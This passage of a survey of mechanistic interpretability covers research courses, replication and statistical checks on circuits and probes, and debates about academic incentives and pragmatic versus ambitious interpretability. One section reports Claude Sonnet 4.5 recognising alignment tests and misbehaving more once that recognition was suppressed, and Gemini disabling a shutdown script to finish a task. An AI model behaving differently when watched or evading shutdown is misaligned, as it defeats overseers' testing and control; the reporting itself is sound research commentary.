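Students who write a new paper learn things that exercises cannot easily teach. They have to choose a question, find out whether the model can do the task, build their own data, and defend their results every week. The mixed teams also chose topics that computer scientists alone might not have chosen. For example, one team had a prediction to test because an economist knows that uncertainty should drive money into Treasury bonds.

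Students have much less time to find out whether they are right. Several of the experiments that most impressed the class in April were only days old, and the teams had no time left to repeat them with other data or models. Bau's lab told students at the start that well-checked negative results were publishable, but all six teams built their final talks around a positive finding. The team studying power also reported mixed results. Novelty was one of the five criteria for choosing a project, so repeating an earlier study could only be a first step, as it was for the geography team.

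Students on Stanford's project learn how much work goes into one figure, but someone else has already chosen the question and knows roughly what the answer should look like. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the groups can discover that two methods produce different explanations of the same model, which a team with one project and one deadline might never notice.

It is too early to say how often such courses lead to publication. None of the six Northeastern projects seems to have produced a public paper by December 2026, but some could be under anonymous review. A Saarland student posted what appears to be a term paper, since the seminar's name is in its header. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a version of the Mary task that used symbols instead of English. A single layer with two attention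 heads was enough to solve it, compared with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The smaller circuit does not process real sentences, but the whole model was small enough for one student to train and examine during a seminar.

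## Replication and statistical checks, 2025 to 2026

Northeastern's student teams had no time to repeat their experiments on other data. Published papers often skipped this step too, and seldom stated how much a circuit would have changed with different sentences. In 2025 a group at Grenoble Alpes University in France began to measure such changes, and in 2026 the BlackboxNLP workshop asked researchers to retest published findings. Two earlier papers had shown why such checks might matter.

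### A neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google, including Viégas and Wattenberg, found that a neuron can easily appear to have a clear but wrong meaning when researchers use only one collection of text. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia they began with dates, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

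Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated a neuron most strongly, but in only 14% of the random sets. Both also found one in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along randomly chosen directions, which BERT has no particular reason to use. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Sentences from each collection also occupy their own region of BERT's activations, which helps explain why the patterns differed between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test their interpretations on several datasets.

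### Formal tests for six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, one of the prize papers at the Vienna workshop, put six published circuits through three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the model outscores the circuit, which they took to mean on 40% to 60% of examples.
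- **Independence.** If the researcher disables the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no relation to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

Two circuits that researchers had built into small models by hand passed all three tests. The circuit for induction, which continues a repeated sequence, failed only equivalence, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed only minimality. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary sentence failed all three, as did a circuit in GPT-2 small for choosing a year later than a given one. Shi's team could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary circuit, and about half from the year circuit, without making them less faithful. But both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits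 containing 90% of the model's connections.

A circuit passes the first two tests when the data show no clear difference, so a bad circuit could pass if the researchers used too few examples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They also did not check whether the same method would have found each circuit again with other data.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals were related to the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 1,000 regions where nothing is happening and accepts any result with a probability below 5%, about 50 will pass by chance.

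Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They collected studies in which researchers had applied standard methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing:

| Method | What it produced on random networks |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Images that still looked like sensible explanations |
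| Probes | Accurate readings of linguistic information |
| Sparse autoencoders | Directions that seemed to have clear meanings |
| Circuit discovery | Many incompatible circuits |
| Causal abstraction | Algorithms that the network appeared to carry out |

The last result depends on how freely researchers may match the algorithm to the network, as Sutter and colleagues' proof showed.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on trained and random versions of Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, the two kinds of SAE reconstructed activations about equally well. They also got similar scores when a language model described each direction and a program tested how well that description predicted the direction's activity. High average scores of this kind are therefore weak evidence that an SAE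 has found something the model learned. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variation in such scores comes from how researchers set up the scoring.

Correcting for the number of tests would have fixed the salmon study, but it does not fix most of these cases. A probe can do much better than chance on a network with random weights, because random layers preserve some of the information in the input. For example, if the word "wonderful" always produces roughly the same pattern, a probe can learn to associate that pattern with favourable film reviews.

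### Comparing with random networks

The remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks of the same design. Suppose a researcher makes *B* random networks, and *n* of them score at least as well as the trained one. The estimated probability of such a good score from a random network is

$$p = \frac{1+n}{B+1}$$

If a probe reads sentiment from a trained model with 80% accuracy, and none of 20 random networks reaches 80%, then *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network reaches 80%, *p* rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer statistically significant.

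Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues compared probes on BERT with probes on random networks, using three tasks and 100 random networks for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat chance at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better than those on random networks only in the middle layers. Their accuracy in the other layers is therefore not evidence that BERT computed parts of speech there, although those layers may still contain the information, since a word's identity already reveals much about its part of speech.

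The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. This time the researchers kept the model's learned token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last few layers the difference was far too large to be chance. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

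The change of method in the third task shows that researchers have to choose what to randomise. They can compare a trained network with a fully random one to test whether training matters at all, or keep the trained token vectors and randomise the rest to test what the layers add. These comparisons need not take much compute, since researchers can also randomise a few layers or rotate the activations at random, without training any new networks.

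### Two circuits that fit equally well

An explanation can pass this test even when other explanations also fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a tiny network whose input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Disabling a part sets it to 0.

If a researcher disables *B*, the output still equals *X*, so a circuit containing only *A* is perfectly faithful. So are a circuit containing only *B* and one containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the true mechanism, and gives no reason to choose between *A* and *B*. More data would not distinguish the three circuits, because they all always give the right answer.

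A different experiment does distinguish these circuits. When *X* is 0, forcing *A* to 1 makes the network output 1, but the circuit containing only *B* would still output 0, which rules it out. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out the circuit containing only *A* in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both. Here the researcher knew which parts to force. Finding the right experiment is much harder in a language model, where backup heads may take over only on some inputs.

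The paper therefore recommends that researchers state exactly which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. If several explanations fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them.

### Why a circuit needs an error estimate

Even when only one circuit is correct, a researcher who looks at too few sentences may pick another. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of two connections, P and Q, on five sentences and keeps the one with the larger average:

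| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

The researcher reports P. To see how much this depends on the sample, the researcher can use bootstrap resampling, which means drawing five sentences at random from the same five, allowing repeats, and recalculating the averages. If the draw is sentences 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, P averages 1.0 and Q averages 2.0, so the researcher would report circuit Q instead. Across all possible draws, P wins 53% of the time and Q wins 40%, and the rest are ties. A paper that reported only P would not show how close the result was.

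Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this kind of instability in real models in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions, on the Mary sentences, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing a later year. They posted the paper in October 2025, and the details here come from the revised version that ICML published in 2026.

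Exact measurements of every connection in GPT-2 small showed that a connection's effect typically varied between sentences by about half its average size. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the fast approximation that many circuit methods use, the variation was often larger than the average.

They then made 100 resampled datasets for each model and task, and ran circuit discovery on each. They compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two identical circuits score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0. They also repeated the process with new sentences from the same generator and, for two of the tasks, with paraphrased prompts. The average scores were:

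| Task and model | Resampled data | New sentences | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mary, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary, Llama (instructions) | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama (instructions) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
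| Agreement, Llama (instructions) | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if it averages above 0.8 on at least 100 resampled datasets. Only one of the eight combinations meets that standard.

The instability may be less serious than it looks in the first column. Samples of new sentences should vary by chance about as much as resampled ones, yet they produced much more consistent circuits, so resampling may exaggerate the problem unless the new samples were larger. Some of the least stable circuits also matched the full model very poorly. On resampled data, Llama's circuits for the Mary sentences gave a different answer from the full model about two-thirds of the time, and few researchers would publish such a circuit. GPT-2 small's circuits differed from the full model only 11% of the time and were much more stable.

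Choices about method also had large effects. For the later-year task in the instruction-trained Llama, one setting produced a circuit with 28 connections and another produced one with 10. Their outputs differed from the model's on 19% and 20% of examples, respectively, but the circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). In GPT-2 small, changing the amount of noise used to corrupt the input also changed which connections seemed important.

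Despite this variation, the circuits partly overlapped. Only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections appeared in any of the 330 circuits found for the later-year task with different settings or data. A few appeared in more than four-fifths of the circuits. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so circuits could share a stable core and still score low because their less important connections differ.

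The study covers only EAP and its relatives on three simple tasks. Méloux and colleagues expect similar problems with other methods, because these also average effects over a sample and then keep some connections and drop others. Other researchers have begun to study related questions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, examines the consistency and specificity of circuits.

### The 2026 reproducibility track

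Replications may be hard to publish, especially when they confirm the original result. In 2026 BlackboxNLP opened a special track for them, with double-blind review and a six-page limit. The organisers encouraged comparisons with random baselines, reports of effect sizes, and tests on other datasets and models.

Alongside the track they ran a Reproducibility Challenge, with entries due at the end of July. BlackboxNLP (2026) let entrants choose a published paper and test it in one or more of four ways:

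- **Baselines:** does the method still win if its competitors are tuned properly, or if the comparison includes newer or trivial methods?
- **Ablation:** which parts of the method are responsible for its results?
- **Generalisability:** does the finding hold for other models, tasks or software, such as NDIF?
- **Evaluation:** does the method still look good on other measures, or when people try to use it?

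The organisers said they wanted to enrich earlier work rather than question its validity, though adding a stronger baseline inevitably does both to some degree. They explicitly welcomed negative results.

The challenge page lists seven examples of useful critical or follow-up work. They include the dead salmon paper, the BERT illusion, and the paper showing that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly after all. Two others report that SAEs make harmful reconstruction errors and that probes may only be picking up clues in the text. A sixth reports that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, are hard to use. The seventh is more encouraging. In it, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, all workshop organisers, found that SAEs can steer models well if researchers select the right features. The page cites only two of the seven as conference or workshop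 papers and the rest as preprints or forum posts, which supports the organisers' view that this kind of research lacks a suitable venue.

BlackboxNLP scheduled its 2026 workshop for 28 October in Budapest, with most accepted papers presented as posters. It is not clear how many teams entered the challenge or how many of the findings they tested held up. Those numbers would help show how common failure is, which the dead salmon paper cannot show because it collected examples of failure.

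### Averages and case studies

A researcher who has spent months studying one network in detail might object that these tests suit a different kind of claim. An error estimate measures how much an average might change with another sample, but Nanda and colleagues' addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run them all instead of sampling. There is also no obvious way to combine Olah and colleagues' seven lines of evidence about curve detectors into a single score and compare it with the scores of random networks.

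Averaging over many sentences can also hide differences between them that a case study would show. If a connection matters a lot for some sentences and hardly at all for others, the model may be handling them in different ways. A circuit averaged over all of them might then describe none of them well, and separating the cases would be better than reporting a wider margin of error. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the individual prompt as its unit of analysis.

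A later revision of the dead salmon paper accepts part of this objection by exempting exploratory research, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. But it argues that anyone who claims to have found a network's one true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others, which detail alone does not provide. Patching one head on one sentence gives a result with no sampling error, but if another head could have done the same job, the result does not show where the mechanism is.

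Many case studies also make claims that go beyond the cases they examined. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness figure is an average over many sentences, and the label "name mover" describes what a head usually does. The explanation of neuron 221 looked convincing until the researchers tried a second dataset. The objection is therefore strongest for small networks that someone can test completely, and even then it applies only to claims about that one network. Networks trained with other settings can add differently, so a claim about how transformers learn addition must be tested on several networks.

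The checks can also be wrong. In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned of another illusion, in which swapping part of a model's activations changes the answer through an alternative pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under that definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to Makelov's team's training and evaluation. Wu's group had an interest in the outcome, since its own method, distributed alignment search, was among those criticised. Still, a check that rejects good explanations is a problem, and researchers can look for this by testing each new check on small models with known mechanisms, as Shi's team did.

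## How academic incentives changed methods and questions

Mechanistic interpretability changed considerably between 2022 and 2026, and its move into universities is only one possible reason. Another is the language model boom. At five large AI conferences, Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Any subject connected to language models would have gained new people and tools in those years, regardless of who reviewed its papers.

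Company researchers are a rough comparison group for academics. They also publish at conferences, but their jobs depend on it much less than a doctoral student's or an untenured professor's. If their methods and questions changed in the same way as academics' did, peer review was probably not the main cause. The comparison is only rough because the two groups read each other's work and often write papers together. A better study would follow what researchers worked on before and after they moved to a university, but no one seems to have done one.

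### Scores in place of case studies

Conference reviewers could have pushed researchers away from long manual studies and towards automated methods that rank connections and report a number. A reviewer has a few weeks to judge several papers. Reading a table of scores takes minutes, while checking what Wang and colleagues wrote about each of the 26 attention heads in their circuit would take days. Automated methods also run on many models and tasks, so a paper can report more scores. The dates are consistent with this explanation, since the Mary circuit and the account of addition on a circle reached a conference in 2023 and the MIB leaderboard followed in 2025.

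Company researchers also pursued scores that were easy to measure, even though no thesis committee required it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged them by how accurately they reproduced activations with a given number of active features. The team now regards this as a serious tactical error. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score meant. The team learned more by testing whether a probe built from a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe. The researchers had expected that it would, but it mostly did not.

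Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), by contrast, complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most machine learning papers have to show gains on established benchmarks, while an interpretability paper can be accepted for the novelty of its method alone. If they are right, reviewers have not pressed hard for benchmark scores. Model size better explains the shift from case studies to automated methods, since nobody can inspect thousands of attention heads by hand, though reviewers may have hastened it. To find out by how much, someone would have to sort several years of conference papers and forum posts into case studies and automated methods and compare the trends.

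### Small models and the Mary sentences

A student with three months until a deadline has good reasons to choose GPT-2 small and the Mary sentences. Experiments run quickly, earlier results are available for comparison, and reviewers already know the task. Most of the papers in NDIF's count used weak models. Orgad and colleagues add that many studies look only at the next token a model predicts, although people use models to write whole answers.

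Researchers without a deadline also like small models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) hopes for a fully interpretable GPT-1, a 2018 model about the size of GPT-2 small. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI and could study far larger models. One reader replied that the field should return to one-layer models and understand them completely before moving on to two layers and then four. Google DeepMind disagrees. It can study Gemini instead, and it holds projects on GPT-2 small to a higher standard because their findings may be quirks of that model.

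The size of the models therefore has several good explanations besides the conference calendar, including hardware, the labour of interpretation, and a considered belief that small models should come first. The calendar better explains why researchers kept using familiar tasks. A researcher who tries a new task on GPT-2 small needs no extra hardware but loses the ready-made comparison with earlier work, which reviewers like to see. Even the BlackboxNLP competition's required tests mostly used the Mary sentences.

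### The rush to sparse autoencoders

In October 2023 Anthropic reported that it had used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the activations of a one-layer transformer into thousands of features, most of which people could interpret. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the "flurry" of work that followed, listing eleven examples from 2024, and point out that NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse representations since 2018. It looks as if academics ignored their own literature until a famous company took up the idea, then produced variants of the company's method. Variants make convenient papers because the original method serves as the baseline and reviewers already accept that the subject matters.

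However, at least five of the eleven examples came from companies, with one from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and three from Google DeepMind. A sixth is a tweet by Nora Belrose announcing that the nonprofit EleutherAI was releasing SAEs for a Llama model. Another is the project that tested SAEs on Othello and chess to find out whether they worked. People who had little need to publish took up SAEs just as eagerly as anyone else, because they hoped SAEs would make any activation readable.

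Academic incentives may matter more when a research trend is ending than when it is starting. By late 2025 DeepMind's team had decided that SAEs did not justify so much of the field's effort, and it could move its people to other work. A doctoral student with two chapters on SAEs is less free to switch, and researchers can keep publishing new designs as long as reviewers accept small gains. This is a guess, but counting SAE papers by year and employer would test it.

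### Older literature, causal tests and baselines

Peer review's most plausible effect was to make researchers more aware of older work. Nobody could force a popular online guide to include older research, but a conference paper needs a related work section, and its reviewers may have written the papers it omits. University surveys and reading lists went back much further. Some of the pressure came from outside formal review, since the dispute over who had done the work first took place mostly on social media, but nearly all of it came from academics, and companies had no obvious reason of their own to look for old ACL papers.

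Reviewers had less influence on the use of causal tests. The newer researchers adopted activation patching because they wanted to find mechanisms, and Wang and colleagues had tested their indirect object identification circuit before ICLR decided on the paper.

The push for baselines came from both inside and outside academia. By the late 2010s, NLP researchers were using controls with their probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe think mechanistic researchers' linear probes and SAEs have many of the same weaknesses, so those researchers could have borrowed the same remedies. Academics also led the work on benchmarks and on tests with random networks. But funders made comparisons with baselines a condition of some grants, and DeepMind's team now tells researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything elaborate. The team credits people in both academia and the AI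 safety community with recognizing this earlier.

Conference reviewers do not seem to have been especially strict, since Orgad and colleagues still found in 2026 that many papers lack serious comparisons with other approaches. Academics deserve much of the credit for better baselines, but it is less clear that their conferences helped. ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone could check how often a reviewer asked for a baseline and the authors added it.

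### Wider questions or different people

Many of the newer researchers came to the subject because they feared what AI might do, whereas university groups now study grammar, theory of mind and the geometry of concepts. NLP researchers were looking for linguistic structure inside neural networks before the field had its name, so universities' entry into the field did not introduce all of these questions. Saphra and Wiegreffe reported in 2024 that linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, were still niche interests among mechanistic researchers, though growing.

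*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) describes three purposes for the research in Bau's lab. The first is to detect when a model's output differs from what it internally represents, the problem Schmidt Sciences wanted to fund. The second is to help people learn from models, so that AI does not "make us all dumb". The third is to understand what thinking is, now that humans are no longer the only example. Bau considers the second the most important and says the field does too little work on it.

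Natural scientists have also joined the field. *Mechanistic interpretability to interpret scientific data* (Locatello, 2026), a talk at ICML in July 2026, was about using the field's methods on scientific data. Mathematicians planned a week at UCLA on the field's foundations. Universities widened the range of questions mainly by bringing in people who already had other questions, and this could have happened without peer review changing anyone's mind. Researchers can also take an interest in physics outside a university and without losing interest in safety. *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* (2026) describes an April 2026 workshop on statistical physics and AI safety, whose organisers want statistical guarantees about what a model can do and how it might fail.

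### Who uses the findings

The people who review interpretability papers are often interpretability researchers, so a paper can succeed without being useful to anyone else. In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues tried to measure how much other NLP researchers use this work. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, made up of all the papers from ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. Both conferences have had a track for "interpretability and analysis" since 2020, a broad category that also covers studies of models' behaviour. For papers from elsewhere, they used a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. In tests of whether it could recognise interpretability papers, the classifier was 78% accurate on one set and 88% on another.

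Interpretability papers did well on citations, the usual academic measure. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year, and most citations came from outside the subfield. But other researchers cited the most influential interpretability papers most often as background, less often for a method, and least often to compare results.

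Mosbach and colleagues then looked at 456 papers from other subfields that, according to the database Semantic Scholar, drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third proposed new methods, for example to reduce bias. This is good evidence against the complaint that nobody builds on interpretability. However, the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield mostly introduced popular models, datasets and methods, and 28 of them did not draw heavily on any interpretability paper.

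The researchers also surveyed 138 people in spring 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of those outsiders, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas, and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. Most respondents believed NLP would have progressed more slowly without it, but few thought progress would have been impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest this is because insiders judge the average paper, while outsiders tend to see only the best-known ones.

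The study's starting set of papers leaves out ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the forums, where much of the mechanistic work appeared. Its survey probably over-represents people who like the subject, and 41% of those who answered were doctoral students. Despite these important gaps, the citation results help explain the incentives. A researcher can collect citations from all over NLP, which a hiring committee will count, without changing how anyone builds a model. Some respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," saw nothing wrong with that.

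### The call for actionable research

Others did see a problem, and in July 2025 they held an ICML workshop on "actionable interpretability". According to *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science*, an attendee's account, someone asked the closing panel how to interest other fields when outsiders often consider interpretability not very useful. One panellist replied, not very seriously, that there was no need to convince anyone. The organisers evidently disagreed, and scheduled another workshop for October 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models. In their call for papers, *Workshop on Actionable Interpretability@COLM 2026* (2026), they ask for concrete improvements in areas such as alignment and robustness.

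The position paper by Orgad and colleagues grew partly out of the first workshop. They call research actionable if its findings about a model lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability. They rate research on how precisely it specifies an action and how well anyone has tested that action. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found rates low on both, since their work laid groundwork for others without recommending an action. ROME, the method for editing facts, rates high on both. Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should show a method is worth using by comparing it with ordinary techniques such as prompting, because comparing interpretability methods only with each other amounts to "grading on a curve".

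Orgad and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives. They argue that reviewers accept new methods with no demonstrated use but may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Several of them have organised workshops in the field, so they have seen a lot of reviewing, but they do not count how many applied papers conferences rejected. Their only figure comes from the 2025 workshop on actionability, where at least one reviewer found the work insufficiently actionable in 21.8% of submissions. The share may well be higher elsewhere, because the researchers who submitted had chosen a workshop on that subject.

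Mosbach and Mor Geva, who had both worked on the 2024 citation study, also co-wrote the position paper, which gives a bleaker summary of the study. Its main lesson is now that interpretability's influence is mostly conceptual, and the summary leaves out the new methods that interpretability inspired. The facts had not changed, but they and their co-authors were now arguing for a reform.

Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, gives the field more credit in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a discussion paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He acknowledges that people in the field are used to scepticism and even dismissal, but he lists cases in which interpretability has improved AI. One is H3, which he traces to the discovery of induction heads. In 2023 that kind of influence had been an argument for keeping findings private, but two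 years later Potts presented it to sceptics as an achievement. Orgad and colleagues also count better performance as a success, though they know that some safety researchers consider it a danger. Academic incentives explain this change more easily than the other changes in the field's values, because computer scientists get credit for better models and very little for withholding a result.

Grants may also have contributed. Three of the position paper's twelve authors, Byron Wallace, Isabelle Lee and Naomi Saphra, had funding from Coefficient Giving, which had already asked for comparisons with simpler methods.

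### Pragmatic and ambitious researchers

DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, published its statement around the start of December 2025. Nanda presented the argument at the same time in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). Over the previous year, the team had given up on near-complete reverse engineering of networks. It now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, picks a measurable "proxy task" to stand in for it, and uses whatever method works. In the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

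The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, which seemed suspiciously good, and the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in its activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite all the work put into them. DeepMind's researchers caution that the direction might also have contained something that caused misbehaviour, though they doubt it.

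Sometimes the pragmatic approach means not looking inside the model. Gemini, for example, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they specified that shutting down did, Gemini always complied.

Gao replied within about a week, speaking personally and not for OpenAI. Gao compared pragmatic research to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. This can work, but a proper debugger often reveals that the programmer had made several wrong assumptions. Future AI may also work differently from today's models, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

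As evidence of progress, Gao cites OpenAI's research on models trained with most of their weights at zero. The heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. OpenAI's circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they pass a slightly stricter test of faithfulness. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, as Gao partly concedes, because OpenAI built models that were easier to explain, while Wang and colleagues explained one that already existed.

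Readers on both sites objected. One told DeepMind that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that planning for impact steers people away from important science. Another, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the failure had been foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. A reader of Gao's essay argued that a complete explanation would contain more detail than any person could hold, and that backup heads make even rough guarantees difficult. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the pragmatic approach instead. It argues that methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that do not, so if both are judged on the same task, the research that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

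Bau answered DeepMind with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, which were extremely useful. Nine years later Galileo ground lenses for a telescope and impressed the Venetian Senate by showing it distant ships. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, which had nothing of practical interest, and found the moons of Jupiter. The story supports following curiosity, but it leaves out everyone who did so and found nothing.

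The two camps agree more than their names suggest. DeepMind's team accepts correctly predicting an intervention's effect as a proxy task, and wants some of the field to continue basic research. Gao wants measurable progress. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to work up to them through easier ones.

Both camps also think that incentives discourage the work they want. DeepMind's researchers expect personalities and incentives to push the field towards too much curiosity-driven work. Gao complains that nobody wants to write a paper about a circuit that passes a stricter test but looks no more impressive than the last one. Both could be right, because conferences reward novelty, and each camp wants work that may not look new. A pragmatic researcher might solve an important problem with an old-fashioned probe or a sentence in the prompt, while an ambitious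 one might spend a year confirming the kind of circuit that everyone thought they had already found. A new method with a slightly better score is easier to publish, but neither camp particularly wants that.

Academic incentives now probably favour the pragmatic camp, if they favour either. Funders ask for useful tasks and comparisons. Cheap methods suit university budgets, as DeepMind's team points out. The team also checks after two weeks whether an idea is working, a habit that suits students with deadlines. Full explanations may take longer than a grant or a doctorate. But universities also employ people like Bau, who can defend research with no immediate use and teach students to do it. DeepMind's change of direction is an early test of a prediction Saphra and Wiegreffe made in 2024, that if safety researchers turned away from mechanistic interpretability, some money and people would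 leave and other people would carry on out of scientific curiosity.

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the July 2026 ICML workshop around the dispute. There seems to be no public account of who argued for which side or whether they persuaded anyone.

### Forums and conferences compared

The argument moved much faster online than it could have at conferences. Gao and Bau had both publicly responded to DeepMind by 9 December. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* followed on 18 December and argued that each camp was right about something and missing something. The ICML workshop took place seven months later. Opinions are quicker to write than experiments, and academics can post preprints at any time, but getting them formally reviewed takes months.

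Writers can also correct mistakes quickly on forums. One reader told Bau that Galileo had not been idly curious, because he had long wondered whether the Earth went round the Sun. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph within twelve hours. Conference papers rarely change after publication, and reviewers can be wrong too. At the first Actionable Interpretability workshop, authors could not reply to their reviews.

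Forum readers comment on whatever interests them. Under DeepMind's statement, for example, a long exchange turned to the ethics of virtue and whether game theory had made nuclear war less likely. None of those readers had to check the evidence on SAEs. A conference reviewer must read the whole paper and give a verdict, and can hold it back until the authors add a missing experiment.

Academics now cite online posts much as they cite papers. Orgad and colleagues, for example, cite the essays by Bau, Gao and Nanda's team, and some respondents to Mosbach and colleagues' survey named blog posts among the work that had influenced them. Researchers in the field can therefore build a reputation on forums, but a student who wants a job in an ordinary computer science department still needs conference papers.

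Anyone can read a forum for free and most people can comment, whereas ICML (2024) required even workshop visitors to register, and the meetings were in Vienna and Seoul. But forums also have insiders, whose comments on a draft can change its argument before the public sees it. DeepMind's team thanks 16 people for comments on its draft, including Bau and Martin Wattenberg, and Gao thanks ten, including Nanda and Lindsey. A newcomer without such contacts can still submit a paper to a conference, where reviewers who do not know the author's name have to read it.
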